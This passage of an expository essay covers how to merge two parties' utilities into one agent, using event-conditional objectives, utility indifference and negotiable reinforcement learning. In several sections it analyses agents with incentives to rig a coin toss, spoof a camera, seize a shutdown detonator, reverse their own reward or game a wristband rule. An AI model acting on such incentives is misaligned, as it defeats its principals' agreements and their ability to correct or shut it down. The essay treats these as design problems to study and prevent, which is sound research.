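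That makes a merger possible but not necessarily wise. In Dai's safe example, a merged agent that averaged the two AIs' beliefs would try neither combination. If it instead used each AI's own probabilities and charged that AI for its own guess, it would try both, because each AI expects 2.7 in return for a dollar it values at 2. If it had to pay for both attempts in advance, both AIs would still approve, although together they would be certain to spend 4 for contents worth only 3.

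It also matters which description of Alice is true. If she bets heavily on heads because she expects heads, evidence that the coin is fair should make her bet less. If she bets heavily because she cares more about what happens on heads, that evidence shouldn't change her bet. Bob can't tell from her bets alone whether he should argue with her about the coin or bargain with her about the price.

### Habits and addictions

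Economists have used history-dependent utility for decades to study more ordinary matters than broken agreements. In models of habit formation, people judge what they consume against what they are used to. A simple version is

u = √(c − 0.5k),

where c is this year's spending and k is last year's, both in thousands of dollars. Someone who spends 26 after a year of spending 20 gets √16 = 4. Someone who spends 26 after a year of spending 34 gets only √9 = 3. An extra dollar is worth more to the second person, though, because the square root rises faster at lower values. High spending in the past therefore makes people less satisfied with any given amount and keener to spend more.

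The formula also affects how people should plan their spending. Suppose somebody spent 20 last year and has 52 to spend over the next two years. Spending 26 in each year gives a total utility of 4 + √13, or about 7.61. Spending 20 and then 32 gives √10 + √22, or about 7.85, because modest spending in the first year keeps the habit down. In the economist Robert Pollak's 1970 model, consumers respond to the habits they have but ignore the effect of today's spending on tomorrow's habits. Kareen Rozen later worked out axioms for people who do take that effect into account.

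Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy applied similar reasoning to addiction in 1988. In their model, past consumption of a drug builds up a stock that gradually decays. For a harmful addiction, a larger stock lowers a person's overall utility but makes the next dose more valuable. The addict foresees both effects and plans accordingly. The model therefore predicts that smokers will cut down as soon as they learn that cigarette prices will rise next year, because smoking now would increase their desire to smoke after the price rises.

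Preferences that depend on the past aren't necessarily unstable. The planner who spends 20 in the first year still wants to spend 32 in the second when it comes, because the same function over the whole history guides both choices. The models also make testable predictions because they specify exactly how the past matters. Without such restrictions, there may be nothing to test.

### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

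Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap A for B, another to swap B for C, and a third to swap C for A. It has A again and is three pennies poorer. Decision theorists usually cite cases like this to show why preferences shouldn't be circular. But if outcomes can include the past, the agent may prefer B on the first trade, C on the second and A on the third. It then gets what it wants by making all three trades, because that is the history it most prefers.

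Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this point against the argument that a sufficiently capable AI system would avoid obviously wasteful behaviour, so it would look like an expected-utility maximiser, and therefore like something that pursues goals. Shah replied that any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to every history in which the agent does exactly what it would do in each situation, and 0 to all others. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground, which maximises its utility if its function assigns 1 to that twitching. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem can't exclude such functions, because it doesn't specify what counts as an outcome.

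In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Ngo found Shah broadly right but thought the issue was more complex than Shah suggested. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but contends that he missed an important connection between obeying the axioms and pursuing goals.

The axioms still constrain choices between lotteries over whole histories. An agent would violate independence, for example, if it preferred one complete life story to another but reversed that preference when each was mixed with the same third story. Hardly anybody faces such choices, though, so an observer of ordinary behaviour will rarely see an agent violate the axioms.

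Knowing that their agent maximises a history-dependent utility function should not reassure Alice and Bob, since an agent that breaks every promise also maximises one. But Shah's objection applies to utility functions that an observer invents afterwards to fit behaviour. If the builders write down a particular function in advance, such as the one for the two tickets, it implies specific behaviour, and the parties can check whether the agent behaves that way.

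### Which differences may count

A similar worry arises about people. A defender of expected utility can remove the violation of independence in Allais's pair of choices by treating "$2,400 for certain" and "$2,400 from a gamble" as different outcomes. The economist Paul Samuelson warned in 1952 that if he answered every counterexample by adding a dimension in this way, critics could fairly call his theories "irrefutable and meaningless".

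*Time, Hope, and Independence* (Faria, 2016) compares several proposals for limiting such redescriptions. Allais would count only differences in the money won. Machina thinks that risks an agent has already borne can matter to its later choices, and he would allow any physically observable difference. Amartya Sen would allow any difference in the world outside the agent's mind.

The philosopher John Broome proposed a different kind of limit in 1991. Under his rule, a difference between two outcomes counts if and only if a rational agent could prefer one of them because of it. In one of Broome's examples, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice thinks that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when it is Rome. His preferences are circular unless it is rational to care about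 cowardice, in which case "staying at home" covers two different outcomes.

"We agreed to this" seems to pass Broome's test. Suppose Alice ends up with the cake. In one history, she and Bob agreed to toss for it and she won. In another, she simply grabbed it. This difference would fail the test only if rationality required everybody to ignore it, which is hard to believe. Most people think a promise gives some reason to keep it, even when nobody will find out. Somebody who thinks only cake can rationally matter would disagree, but that view would also rule out caring about honesty or gratitude.

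"The coin landed heads" is harder to defend on its own. Without an agreement, it would be strange to care whether Alice got the cake on heads or on tails. The toss is a reason to give her the cake only because the parties agreed to let it decide. A utility function that satisfies Broome's rule should therefore depend on the agreement as well as the coin.

Broome's rule permits Bob to care about the agreement but doesn't require it, so if Bob cares only about cake, he still prefers to fight after losing. The rule also depends on a judgement about which preferences are rational. If no coherent set of desires is irrational, a view associated with David Hume, the rule would allow every distinction and the emptiness problem would return.

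Fairness is a harder case than agreement. In a 1967 example from the economist Peter Diamond, one option gives a benefit to person A for certain, and another tosses a coin to decide whether A or B gets it. The coin toss seems better because it gives B a chance, but a weighted sum with equal weights scores the two options the same. A merged agent can prefer the coin toss without violating independence if "B loses after a fair chance" is a better outcome than "B never had a chance". Broome considered two objections to this redescription. The first is that fairness belongs to the process of choosing and not to its result. Broome replied that an outcome includes everything that happens, before the toss as well as after it. The second is that the result is fair because of a branch that never happened, where the coin lands the other way. Broome replied that actual things can have properties that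 concern mere possibilities, just as a ship that never burned could still have been flammable.

Faria notes that Broome later gave up this treatment of Diamond's example. That doesn't undermine "we agreed to this", because an agreement is an event in the history where the loser has to comply. But Garrabrant also suggests that the couple should go to Atlanta even if they never discussed it, because they would have chosen it if they had. Broome's change of view is a problem for this suggestion, since no event in the couple's past corresponds to that agreement.

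Faria also raises a technical difficulty. Savage's proof requires the agent to have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states. If one outcome is "Alice has the cake because she won the toss", the agent must rank an act that produces this outcome in the state where she lost. Such an act is impossible, and it is unclear what ranking it would mean. Broome thought the problem minor, because the expected-utility formula could hold even if this way of deriving it failed. In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's alternative theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, the agent needs preferences only about things it considers possible. The difficulty matters even less for an artificial agent whose builders wrote its utility function, because they don't have to derive the function from preferences, as Savage did, and need values only for histories that can occur.

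## Making the objective depend on the coin toss

People who build a merged agent can choose in advance what every history is worth to it, so they can write the coin toss into its utility function. For the cake, they give the agent Alice's utility function if the coin lands heads and Bob's if it lands tails. This is an event-conditional objective, a history-dependent utility function that switches according to a named past event. If A and B are Alice's and Bob's utility functions and x stands for who gets the cake, then

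u(heads, x) = A(x) and u(tails, x) = B(x).

That gives four pairs of event and outcome:

| | Alice gets the cake | Bob gets the cake |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1 | 0 |
| **Tails** | 0 | 1 |

Before a fair toss, giving the cake to Alice regardless of the result is worth 0.5 to this agent, as is always giving it to Bob. Giving it to Alice on heads and Bob on tails is worth 1, so the agent strictly prefers the plan that the parties agreed on. If the coin lands heads, giving the cake to Alice is worth 1 and giving it to Bob is worth 0, so the agent still wants to follow the plan. An extra delivery cost of 0.01 for Bob's address was enough to sway a merged agent with equal weights, but it doesn't change this agent's choice, because after tails giving the cake to Bob is still worth 0.99 and giving it to Alice is worth 0.

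The agent also obeys the independence axiom, provided that each event–outcome pair counts as a separate outcome. It values "heads, and Alice gets the cake" at 1 and "heads, and Bob gets the cake" at 0. Mixing each of these half and half with "tails, and Bob gets the cake" changes the values to 1 and 0.5, so the agent's preference stays the same. An observer who recorded only who got the cake would see the agent prefer a coin toss to either of its possible results, and would wrongly conclude that it violated the axiom.

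*Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* sets out two weak fairness conditions on preferences over 50:50 lotteries and shows that each conflicts with independence. The merged agent avoids this conflict because it has no general preference for fair lotteries. If someone offers to settle the matter by tossing a second coin, the agent's expected utility from accepting is only 0.5, since the second result will differ from the first half the time.

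Under Broome's rule, "heads" and "tails" can count as different outcomes only if it is rational to care which one occurs, and whether it is rational here depends on the agreement behind the toss. The philosopher Schwarz rejects this kind of limit. Someone who irrationally prefers x to y will still choose x and pay to get it, so a utility function that gives both the same value describes that person badly. The objection seems right for an artificial agent, because its builders need to predict what it will do. If they make it care how a coin landed, it will act on the difference whether or not caring is reasonable.

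### A table for the couple

One reader of Garrabrant's post about the married couple proposed the same device, calling it a "fact-conditional utility function". The couple's merged agent would use Bob's utilities if the job offer came and Alice's if it didn't. In the reader's example, Bob gives Atlanta 0, Boston 0.5 and California 1, while Alice gives Atlanta 0.3 and the other two 0. The merged function should then be:

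| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Offer** | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **No offer** | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The original comment puts the 0.3 under California. This looks like a mistake, because Atlanta is the city Alice likes, and an agent with those values would be indifferent between the two cities it could still choose.

With the slip corrected, the agent goes to California if the offer comes and to Atlanta if it doesn't, and it obeys the independence axiom. The reader thought this removed the appeal of Garrabrant's approach. In the reader's view, agents should care about events in the world, perhaps differently in different branches, and it seemed odd that the couple's preferences would depend on their own probabilities.

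But the table doesn't show why Alice's utilities belong in the second row. Under the couple's earlier illustrative utilities, they would have agreed on Boston as the fallback if the chance of an offer had been 30 per cent, and their agent would have needed a different table. So somebody still has to strike the bargain, using the probabilities at the time, before anybody can write it into an objective.

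### When fixed weights are enough

The couple don't actually need a switch. With those illustrative utilities, their chosen plan gives Bob an expected utility of 0.82 and Alice 0.38. A small gain of ε for Bob raises the product of the two by a fraction ε/0.82, and the same gain for Alice raises it by ε/0.38. Close to the chosen plan, then, maximising the product amounts to maximising a weighted sum, with a weight of 1/0.82 on Bob's utility and 1/0.38 on Alice's. Suppose the couple fix these weights when they sign the agreement and never change them. The cities then score as follows:

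| | Bob's part | Alice's part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1/0.82 = 1.22 | 0.3/0.38 = 0.79 | 2.01 |
| Atlanta | 0.1/0.82 = 0.12 | 0.7/0.38 = 1.84 | 1.96 |
| Boston | 0.9/0.82 = 1.10 | 0.3/0.38 = 0.79 | 1.89 |

An agent with this objective goes to California if it can and otherwise to Atlanta. It doesn't need to remember the job offer or know how likely it was, because the weights already reflect both. The couple would go wrong only if, instead of keeping the old weights, they applied the product rule again after the bad news, when it would favour Boston.

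The range of suitable weights is narrow, though. Alice's weight has to be between 2 and 2.25 times Bob's, and here it is about 2.16 times. Below that range the agent chooses Boston, and above it the agent turns down California even when Bob gets the job. Couples can only guess at each other's utilities, so they could easily pick a weight outside the range. A switch tolerates more error, because it works as long as the right city has the highest value in each row.

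Fixed weights work whenever the agreed plan is the only one that maximises the weighted sum. The agreed plan for the cake is not the only one, because the frontier in that problem is a straight line, so the objective has to depend on the coin toss.

### Why the agent may want heads

Nothing in the cake table refers to a probability of 0.5. Whether the deal is fair depends entirely on the coin, and the agent may have a reason to tamper with it. Suppose that the cake loses some icing on the way to Bob's house, so that the best result after tails is worth only 0.9. If p is the probability of heads, the agent expects

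p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.9 = 0.9 + 0.1p.

The agent's expected utility is 0.95 with a fair coin and 1 if heads is certain. It would therefore give up any amount of utility below 0.05 to guarantee heads, which would reduce Bob's chance of getting the cake from one half to zero.

Even if the cake isn't damaged, a difference like the one between 1 and 0.9 can come from the scale of each party's utilities. Doubling all of Alice's utilities doesn't affect what the agent does after the toss, but it makes heads worth 2 to the agent beforehand, which gives it a much stronger reason to rig the coin. The builders therefore have to choose each party's scale carefully.

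The agent would also be more tempted to cheat if its builders gave it Alice's utility function at the start and replaced it with Bob's after tails. Until the toss, it would care only about Alice. It would value a fair coin at 0.5 and certain heads at 1, so it would gain 0.5 by cheating. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes the general problem that agents still acquiring their values also act on their current ones, which gives them a motive to manipulate the process. An event-conditional objective avoids most of this problem because the agent cares from the start about Bob getting the cake after tails. The only remaining temptation comes from any difference in value between the best result after heads and the best result after tails.

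Even a small gap can lead to pure waste. Suppose the only way to rig the coin damages the cake, leaving it worth 0.97 to Alice. The agent still rigs the coin, since 0.97 is more than 0.95. Alice gets a damaged cake and Bob gets nothing, although the agent could have given Alice an intact cake without touching the coin. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) found a stronger version of this in agents that learn their reward function (the machine learning counterpart of a utility function) while acting on it. Such an agent may accept a sure loss under every function it might learn if it can push the learning towards a function that is easier to satisfy.

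### Making the agent indifferent

The simplest remedy is to add 0.1 to the value of everything that happens after tails. The best result is then worth 1 however the coin lands, so the agent gains nothing by rigging it. After tails, the agent still gives the cake to Bob, because that is worth 1 and giving it to Alice is worth only 0.1.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, worked out the general method for a grimmer case. People have wired an AI with explosives so that they can destroy it if it turns against them. A capable AI that planned to turn against them would first take control of the detonator. Armstrong's idea is to make the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off, without having to understand the rest of its goals. Let X be the event that triggers them, U₁ the AI's expected utility if X happens, and U₀ its expected utility if X doesn't happen. In every world where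 X happens, the builders replace the utility u with

v = u − U₁ + U₀.

If X happens, the AI now expects U₁ − U₁ + U₀ = U₀, the same as if X doesn't happen. If X is the coin landing tails, the correction is −0.9 + 1 = 0.1, which is the bonus.

Armstrong recommends using a quantum measurement for X, or failing that, a coin tossed in a chaotic environment. One reason is that the probability then stays fixed. Another is that if the AI worked out in advance that one result was impossible, it would have to average over worlds with zero probability, which means dividing zero by zero.

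In this method, the builders calculate the correction separately for each history leading up to X, because a single fixed bonus can go out of date. For example, if the agent found a smoother road to Bob's house, so that the cake arrived intact, a win for Bob would be worth 1.1 with the bonus, and the agent would then prefer tails.

However, the exact correction has a serious side effect. Since the agent expects U₀ whatever the probability of X, it acts before the event as if X will never happen. This works in the explosives case, because an AI that ignores the explosives has no reason to go after the detonator. In the cake case, the agent prepares only for heads. Suppose someone offers, before the toss, to add a crumb to the cake if the coin lands heads and to take the whole cake away if it lands tails. The agent accepts because the offer raises U₀ slightly, and Bob loses his chance of a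 cake so that Alice might get an extra crumb.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls this effect "effective disbelief" and treats it as sometimes desirable. The paper compares an agent that is certain a coin will land tails with one whose reward is constant if the coin lands heads. Both will bet on tails at any odds, the first because it expects to win and the second because losing doesn't change its reward.

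For Alice and Bob, the builders can avoid the problem by adjusting both branches to the agreed average, instead of raising tails to the level of heads. With a fair coin, the average is (U₀ + U₁)/2 = 0.95, so they subtract 0.05 after heads and add 0.05 after tails. The agent remains indifferent to the coin's probability, but it refuses the bet, which would reduce the average from 0.95 to about 0.5.

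Designers can easily remove too much motivation in this way. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that designers can always make an agent indifferent to something, in the extreme case by deleting its utility function. But an agent with no utility function has no reason to deliver the cake either, so the difficulty is removing one motive while keeping the agent useful.

Indifference also gives the agent no reason to protect the coin. If the agent notices that the coin is bent, it won't spend even a penny to replace it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) raises a similar problem for AI systems that people may want to shut down. In one of its examples, a system lets people shut it down because avoiding the off switch would be slightly worse by the system's own objective. Good behaviour that depends on such a small difference is brittle, and if designers keep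 a system exactly indifferent, its choice is often undefined. The cake agent likewise tampers with the coin or leaves it alone depending on which is even slightly better by its own objective.

Alternatively, the builders could assign a value of 0 to every history in which anybody tampers with the coin. The agent would then guard the coin. If it saw a 10 per cent chance of tampering, it would give up as much as 0.095 to prevent it. Guarding the coin would distract the agent from the cake, and anyone who could threaten the coin would have leverage over the agent.

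### Choosing how to find out

An agent that can't affect how the coin lands may still be able to affect what counts as the result. Suppose its objective depends on what a camera reports. After tails, it can cover the lens with a picture of a coin showing heads, give Alice the cake and score 1 instead of 0.9. If the objective depends on the coin itself, covering the lens gains the agent nothing, because giving Alice the cake after tails is worth 0 whatever the camera reports.

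Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who is choosing between banking and medicine. The child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends, and asks only one parent. Banking is the easier way to do well: it yields a reward of 10, against 1 for medicine. Consider what the child believes the parents will answer:

- If both parents are certain to agree, and the child doesn't know on which career, it makes no difference whom the child asks. The answer is a fact that the child discovers. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning uninfluenceable.
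- If the child knows that the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child picks a career by picking a parent. This learning process is riggable.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, asking one parent instead of the other doesn't change the odds. The process is therefore unriggable. But the child can still influence it, because whenever the parents disagree, the career depends on whom the child asked.

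An agreement that told the agent to ask a witness how the coin landed would be riggable if the agent could choose whether to ask Alice's friend or Bob's.

Unriggable processes can still lead to bad behaviour. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded for winning with that colour. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward, so that it is rewarded when the other colour wins, but it can't change which colour it will play. It reverses the reward because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. This doesn't rig the process, because the chance that the agent is rewarded for a white win is still 50 per cent.

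Alice and Bob have less to fear from such a reversal. If the agent swapped the rule to "Bob on heads, Alice on tails" before a fair toss, each would still have the even chance they agreed to. If the coin were biased to give Alice a 70 per cent chance, the swap would leave her with 30 per cent. But a process that let the agent change the odds of serving Alice would no longer be unriggable.

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a robot that is a practical counterpart to Armstrong and Leike's career example. Its reward has the same form as the objective for the cake, with a different reward for each event. The robot works at a concert venue that may sell alcohol only to adults. First it decides who gets an "18 and over" wristband. It can ask for proof of age, but loses a point for doing so. Staff check one in a hundred of the people it didn't ask, and it loses a point if they find a mistake. Later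 it works at the bar, where it gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses a point for serving someone without one.

The robot does either job sensibly on its own, but when given both, it hands everybody a wristband. Half the people who come are adults, and appearances are right two thirds of the time, so somebody who looks too young has a 1/3 chance of being an adult. The robot averages about 0.99 points if it gives that person a wristband and later a drink, after allowing for the risk of a check, and zero if it refuses.

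One of their remedies is to base the reward on what would have happened under a default policy. The event changes from "this person has a wristband" to "this person would have a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's age". The robot can't change whether that is true, so it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough.

In the cake example, suppose the coin has already landed and lies under a cup. The agent can look at it or turn it heads up without looking. Its objective depends on how the coin would have lain if the agent had left it alone. If the agent looks, it can follow the result and expects 0.95. If it turns the coin heads up without looking, it can no longer find out the original result, and its best option is to give Alice the cake, for an expected 0.5. This version therefore gives the agent a reason not to tamper with the coin, which the bonus of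 0.1 did not. It offers no protection if Alice turns the coin over, because the objective disregards only the agent's own interference.

The method also requires the result to be fixed already. Armstrong and O'Rourke's formula calculates the probability of the event from the state of the world at the start. If the toss is still to come and nothing in the present settles it, the formula gives heads a probability of 0.5 however the coin later lands. The objective becomes half of Alice's utility plus half of Bob's, and the agent is again indifferent about who gets the cake.

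Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that a counterfactual event doesn't help people who want the real event to control the agent. For such people, they suggest counting the reward only in rare cases that the agent can't influence or recognise. The robot's reward for serving drinks would count only for the people whose age staff had checked. Similarly, a referee could have a 1 per cent chance of secretly replacing the coin with one showing the result of a fresh, fair toss, and the agent's objective could count only the cases where this happened. Rigging the original coin would then gain the agent nothing, because the referee's coin would replace it in every case that counted. If the agent saw heads, it would still give the cake to Alice, in case the referee had put the coin there.

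### Tossing before the agent exists

These precautions are unnecessary if Alice and Bob toss the coin before they build an agent that serves only the winner, since the agent won't exist in time to rig the toss. After the toss, the two designs behave the same way, because an event-conditional agent that knows the coin landed heads ranks its remaining options exactly as an agent with Alice's utility function would.

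As before, a loser who still holds assets can refuse to go ahead. If the parties build the event-conditional agent first, they can inspect it and hand over the cake while each still has an even chance of winning. But they then have to make sure that the agent doesn't interfere with the coin.

They can get most of both advantages by tossing the coin before they build the agent but hiding the result from everybody. A machine could toss the coin and seal a photograph of it in an envelope. Alice and Bob then build an agent whose objective depends on how that coin landed, hand over the cake and let the agent open the envelope. Nobody knows when they sign that they have lost, and the agent can't change a toss that has already happened. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, the result is uninfluenceable, because the agent can only discover it. The weak point is that somebody might look inside the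 envelope before signing or swap the photograph.

### What an all-or-nothing switch wastes

A switch can be much worse for both parties than an ordinary weighted sum when they can divide the prize. With the sliceable cake, where a share x has a utility of √x, a toss for the whole cake gave each party a lower expected utility than an even split did. If the agent switches completely to Alice's utility after heads, it gives her the whole cake, even though the last tenth adds only 0.05 to her utility and would add 0.32 to Bob's. If the winner left the loser a tenth, each party would expect 0.63 before the toss, instead of 0.5. Weights that moved only part of the way towards the winner could produce a similar division.

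The switch also ignores anything the parties learn after the toss. Suppose Alice wins, and Bob then loses all his food in a flood before the agent delivers the cake. The agent still gives the cake to Alice, no matter how little she wants it.

Both parties could have done better by agreeing on an exception. Suppose each has a 10 per cent chance of such an emergency after the toss, they never have one at the same time, and an emergency makes the cake worth 5 to the person affected instead of 1. Under the rigid rule, each has an even chance of getting a cake worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 on average, so each expects 0.7. If the cake instead goes to whoever has an emergency, and the coin decides only when nobody has one, each expects 0.1 × 5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9. Alice and Bob would both choose the second rule before the toss, without having to compare their utilities.

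The exception makes the objective depend on another event, so the earlier problems return. The loser now has a reason to fake an emergency. The agent may also have a reason to cause one, because delivering the cake would then score 5 instead of 1. The builders can remove that motive by scoring an emergency as −4 without the cake and 1 with it. The cake still makes a difference of 5 to the person affected, but the agent gains nothing by causing an emergency, such as by flooding Bob's kitchen.

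## Weights that change as events unfold

An objective can respond to events without switching completely from one party to the other. The merged agent can keep maximising a weighted sum of their utilities but change the weights as events unfold. For example, if winning the toss doubled a party's weight, the agent would give the winner four fifths of the sliceable cake and the loser one fifth. Each party's expected utility before the toss would then be 0.67, which is better for both than a complete switch.

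The builders could choose any rule for changing the weights, but if they want a Pareto-optimal bargain, facts about the parties sometimes determine the rule. These facts include how the parties' forecasts differ, how patient they are and whether they can walk away.

### Parties who make different forecasts

Suppose Alice thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and Bob thinks there is a 10 per cent chance. Their merged agent starts with equal weights. Both would like it to favour Alice if it rains and Bob if it stays dry, because each expects to come out ahead. The agent can do this by multiplying each party's weight by the probability that the party gave to what then happened:

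new weight = old weight × the party's probability for the observed event.

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, their new weights, rescaled to add up to 1, are 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob after rain, and the reverse after a dry day.

The rule comes from working out the best plan in advance. Let r be what the agent does if it rains and d what it does if it stays dry. By her own forecast, Alice expects 0.9·A(r) + 0.1·A(d), where A is her utility function. By his, Bob expects 0.1·B(r) + 0.9·B(d). With equal weights, the agent should maximise the total, which is the same as

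[0.9·A(r) + 0.1·B(r)] + [0.1·A(d) + 0.9·B(d)].

The agent chooses r and d separately, so it does best by maximizing each bracket. If it rains, only the first bracket matters, where Alice's utility counts nine times as much as Bob's.

Critch (2017) proved the general result in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*. When two parties have different beliefs, a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if it follows this rule from some pair of starting weights and uses each party's own beliefs to estimate how well an action will serve that party. If the parties have the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the result reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

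In Critch's main example, a robot will find a cake and can give it to Alice, give it to Bob or split it equally between them. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice on red and to Bob on green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the second plan.

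No fixed weights make the robot give the whole cake to a different person depending on the colour it sees. If Alice has between one third and two thirds of the total weight, the robot always halves the cake, and outside that range it always gives the whole cake to the same person. (At exactly one third or two thirds it could break ties by colour, but one party would then expect at most 20.) With moving weights, Alice has 0.9 of the total after the robot sees red. Giving her the whole cake then scores 27, halving it scores 20 and giving it all to Bob scores 3. If Alice and Bob disagreed less, with forecasts of 60 and 40 per cent, giving Alice the whole cake after red would score only 18, and the robot would halve it whatever the colour.

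Critch describes the agent as settling a bet in which the parties stake influence over the agent instead of money. The proof uses an imaginary coin. One side means that the world works as Alice believes and that her utility function is the right one to maximise, and the other side means the same for Bob. The agent never sees the coin, but everything it observes is evidence about how it landed. The agent's weights are its current probabilities for the two sides, and it updates them with Bayes' rule, which is the multiplication above. Critch calls the coin a fiction because observing the world doesn't normally show whose utility function is correct.

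The betting agent has less reason to tamper with events than an agent that switches according to a coin toss. Suppose the robot could put a red filter over its camera, and Alice and Bob both know what the filter does. Both would then be certain of seeing red, so the weights would stay equal and the robot would halve the cake. The expected value of the robot's objective is 20 with the filter and 27 without it, so the robot doesn't use the filter. But Alice would gain by secretly fitting one, because the robot would count the red image as a success for her forecast.

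The rule doesn't solve the original problem of the indivisible cake. If Alice and Bob both think a coin is fair, each assigns a probability of 0.5 to whichever side lands up, so the toss leaves their weights equal. Critch acknowledges that the rule may leave several plans tied, some worse for one party than having no agreement. One suggestion is to adjust the parties' utilities very slightly so that the frontier curves, which would let the weights pick a single point on it.

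### When a party loses the bet

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell tested a betting agent on a simulated frozen lake, a grid with two goals. The agent served two principals, the parties it acted for. One wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that one move in five would go astray on the ice.

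In the first run, every move succeeded. The agent started towards goal 2 but turned towards goal 1 after eight moves. The principal who expected slippery ice had given eight successes in a row a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17. The principal who wanted goal 1 had given them a probability of 1, so that principal's relative weight had grown about sixfold. The same agent then ran on slippery ice, where its first move went astray. The principal who wanted goal 1 had considered this impossible, so that principal's weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

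A weight of zero stays zero whatever it is multiplied by, so parties should avoid claiming to be certain. Smaller disagreements also compound. If Alice gives each rainy day a probability of 60 per cent and Bob gives it 50 per cent, thirty rainy days in a row raise her relative weight about 237-fold.

Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing principal would expect at each point in a run. From every point on the agent's path, they ran 100 simulations in which the world worked as that principal believed. In the first run, the loser's expected reward fell sharply once the agent turned towards the other goal. In the second, it collapsed after the first slip. They warn that a party in this position may be tempted to stop cooperating. The agent still prefers to honour the bet, but the losing party has the same kind of reason to back out as Bob has after losing the toss.

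Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, makes a different objection, that settling the principals' bets is socially suboptimal if the agent has better information than they do. Suppose the robot knows that red and green are equally likely. Then the bet gives Alice and Bob 15 each on average, while halving the cake would give them 20 each. No probability of red makes the bet better for both. If that probability is q, Alice gets 30q on average and Bob gets 30(1 − q), for a total of 30, while halving the cake gives them a total of 40. They can both expect 27 only because at least one of them is badly wrong. Pitis concludes that people should try to reconcile the forecasts.

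Critch's theorem assumes that the parties already know each other's beliefs and have finished adjusting their own in response. In a later version of the paper, Critch adds that the theorem also applies if the parties keep disagreeing and the machine can't mediate. If the robot can show Alice and Bob its evidence before they sign, they should stop wanting the bet. If they don't believe the robot, they will still prefer an agent that bets to one that halves the cake. So Pitis's objection seems right about what would be good for them, but it gives them no reason to sign a different agreement if they still disagree.

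It may also be hard to tell a stubborn party from a dishonest one. Critch notes that parties might misreport their beliefs to influence the machine, and leaves open how to give them a reason to be honest. If Bob knows something Alice doesn't, Critch suggests that she might give up some of her weight in return for his information, which would be a more useful trade than a bet against someone better informed.

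### Parties who differ in patience

Alice and Bob may agree about all the facts but differ in how much they care about the future. A party's discount factor is the value it places on each period as a fraction of the value it places on the one before. Pitis shows that when parties have different discount factors, a merged agent with fixed weights may be unable to keep to its own plans.

Pitis's example is a single person with two objectives, work and play. In each period the person does one or the other. Play yields 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, so most of its value lies in the present. Work yields 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. With equal weights, four possible plans have these values:

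| Plan | From play | From work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the person faces the same table, so the best plan is again to play that day and work afterwards. If the person reasons this way every day, they play forever and end up with 1.00, the worst total of the four.

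Pitis proves that the trouble is general. The theorem uses four conditions:

- The parties and the group all satisfy the axioms of expected utility.
- The parties and the group are all dynamically consistent, so each ranks tomorrow's options today in the same way as it will tomorrow.
- If every party is indifferent between two prospects, so is the group.
- The group has a ranking whatever the parties' preferences are, and each party's preferences can affect that ranking.

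No group preference can meet all four if it ignores the past and the parties may have different discount factors. To see why, compare two plans that start tomorrow. Suppose that, by tomorrow's reckoning, one is better than the other by ΔA for Alice and by ΔB for Bob, where either number may be negative. Harsanyi's theorem requires the group to use a weighted sum. If γ stands for a discount factor and w for a weight, the difference between the plans is worth

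w(Alice)·γ(Alice)·ΔA + w(Bob)·γ(Bob)·ΔB

to the group today. Tomorrow, with the same weights, it will be worth w(Alice)·ΔA + w(Bob)·ΔB. Unless the discount factors are equal, some pairs of plans will make one sum positive and the other negative, and the group will change its mind overnight.

The way out is to let the weights depend on the past:

new weight = old weight × the party's discount factor.

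In the example, work and play both start with a weight of 1. In the first period, play is worth 0.5 and work is worth 0.3, so the person plays. The weight of play then falls to 0.5 and the weight of work to 0.9. In the second period, play is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the person works. Work's weight relative to play grows by a factor of 1.8 with each further period, and the person keeps working as planned.

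With constant discount factors, these weights depend only on how many periods have passed, so the agent could determine them by keeping track of time. Pitis also allows discount factors that vary with the situation and the action, in which case the weights depend on what has happened. In either case, the agent needs only one extra number for each objective.

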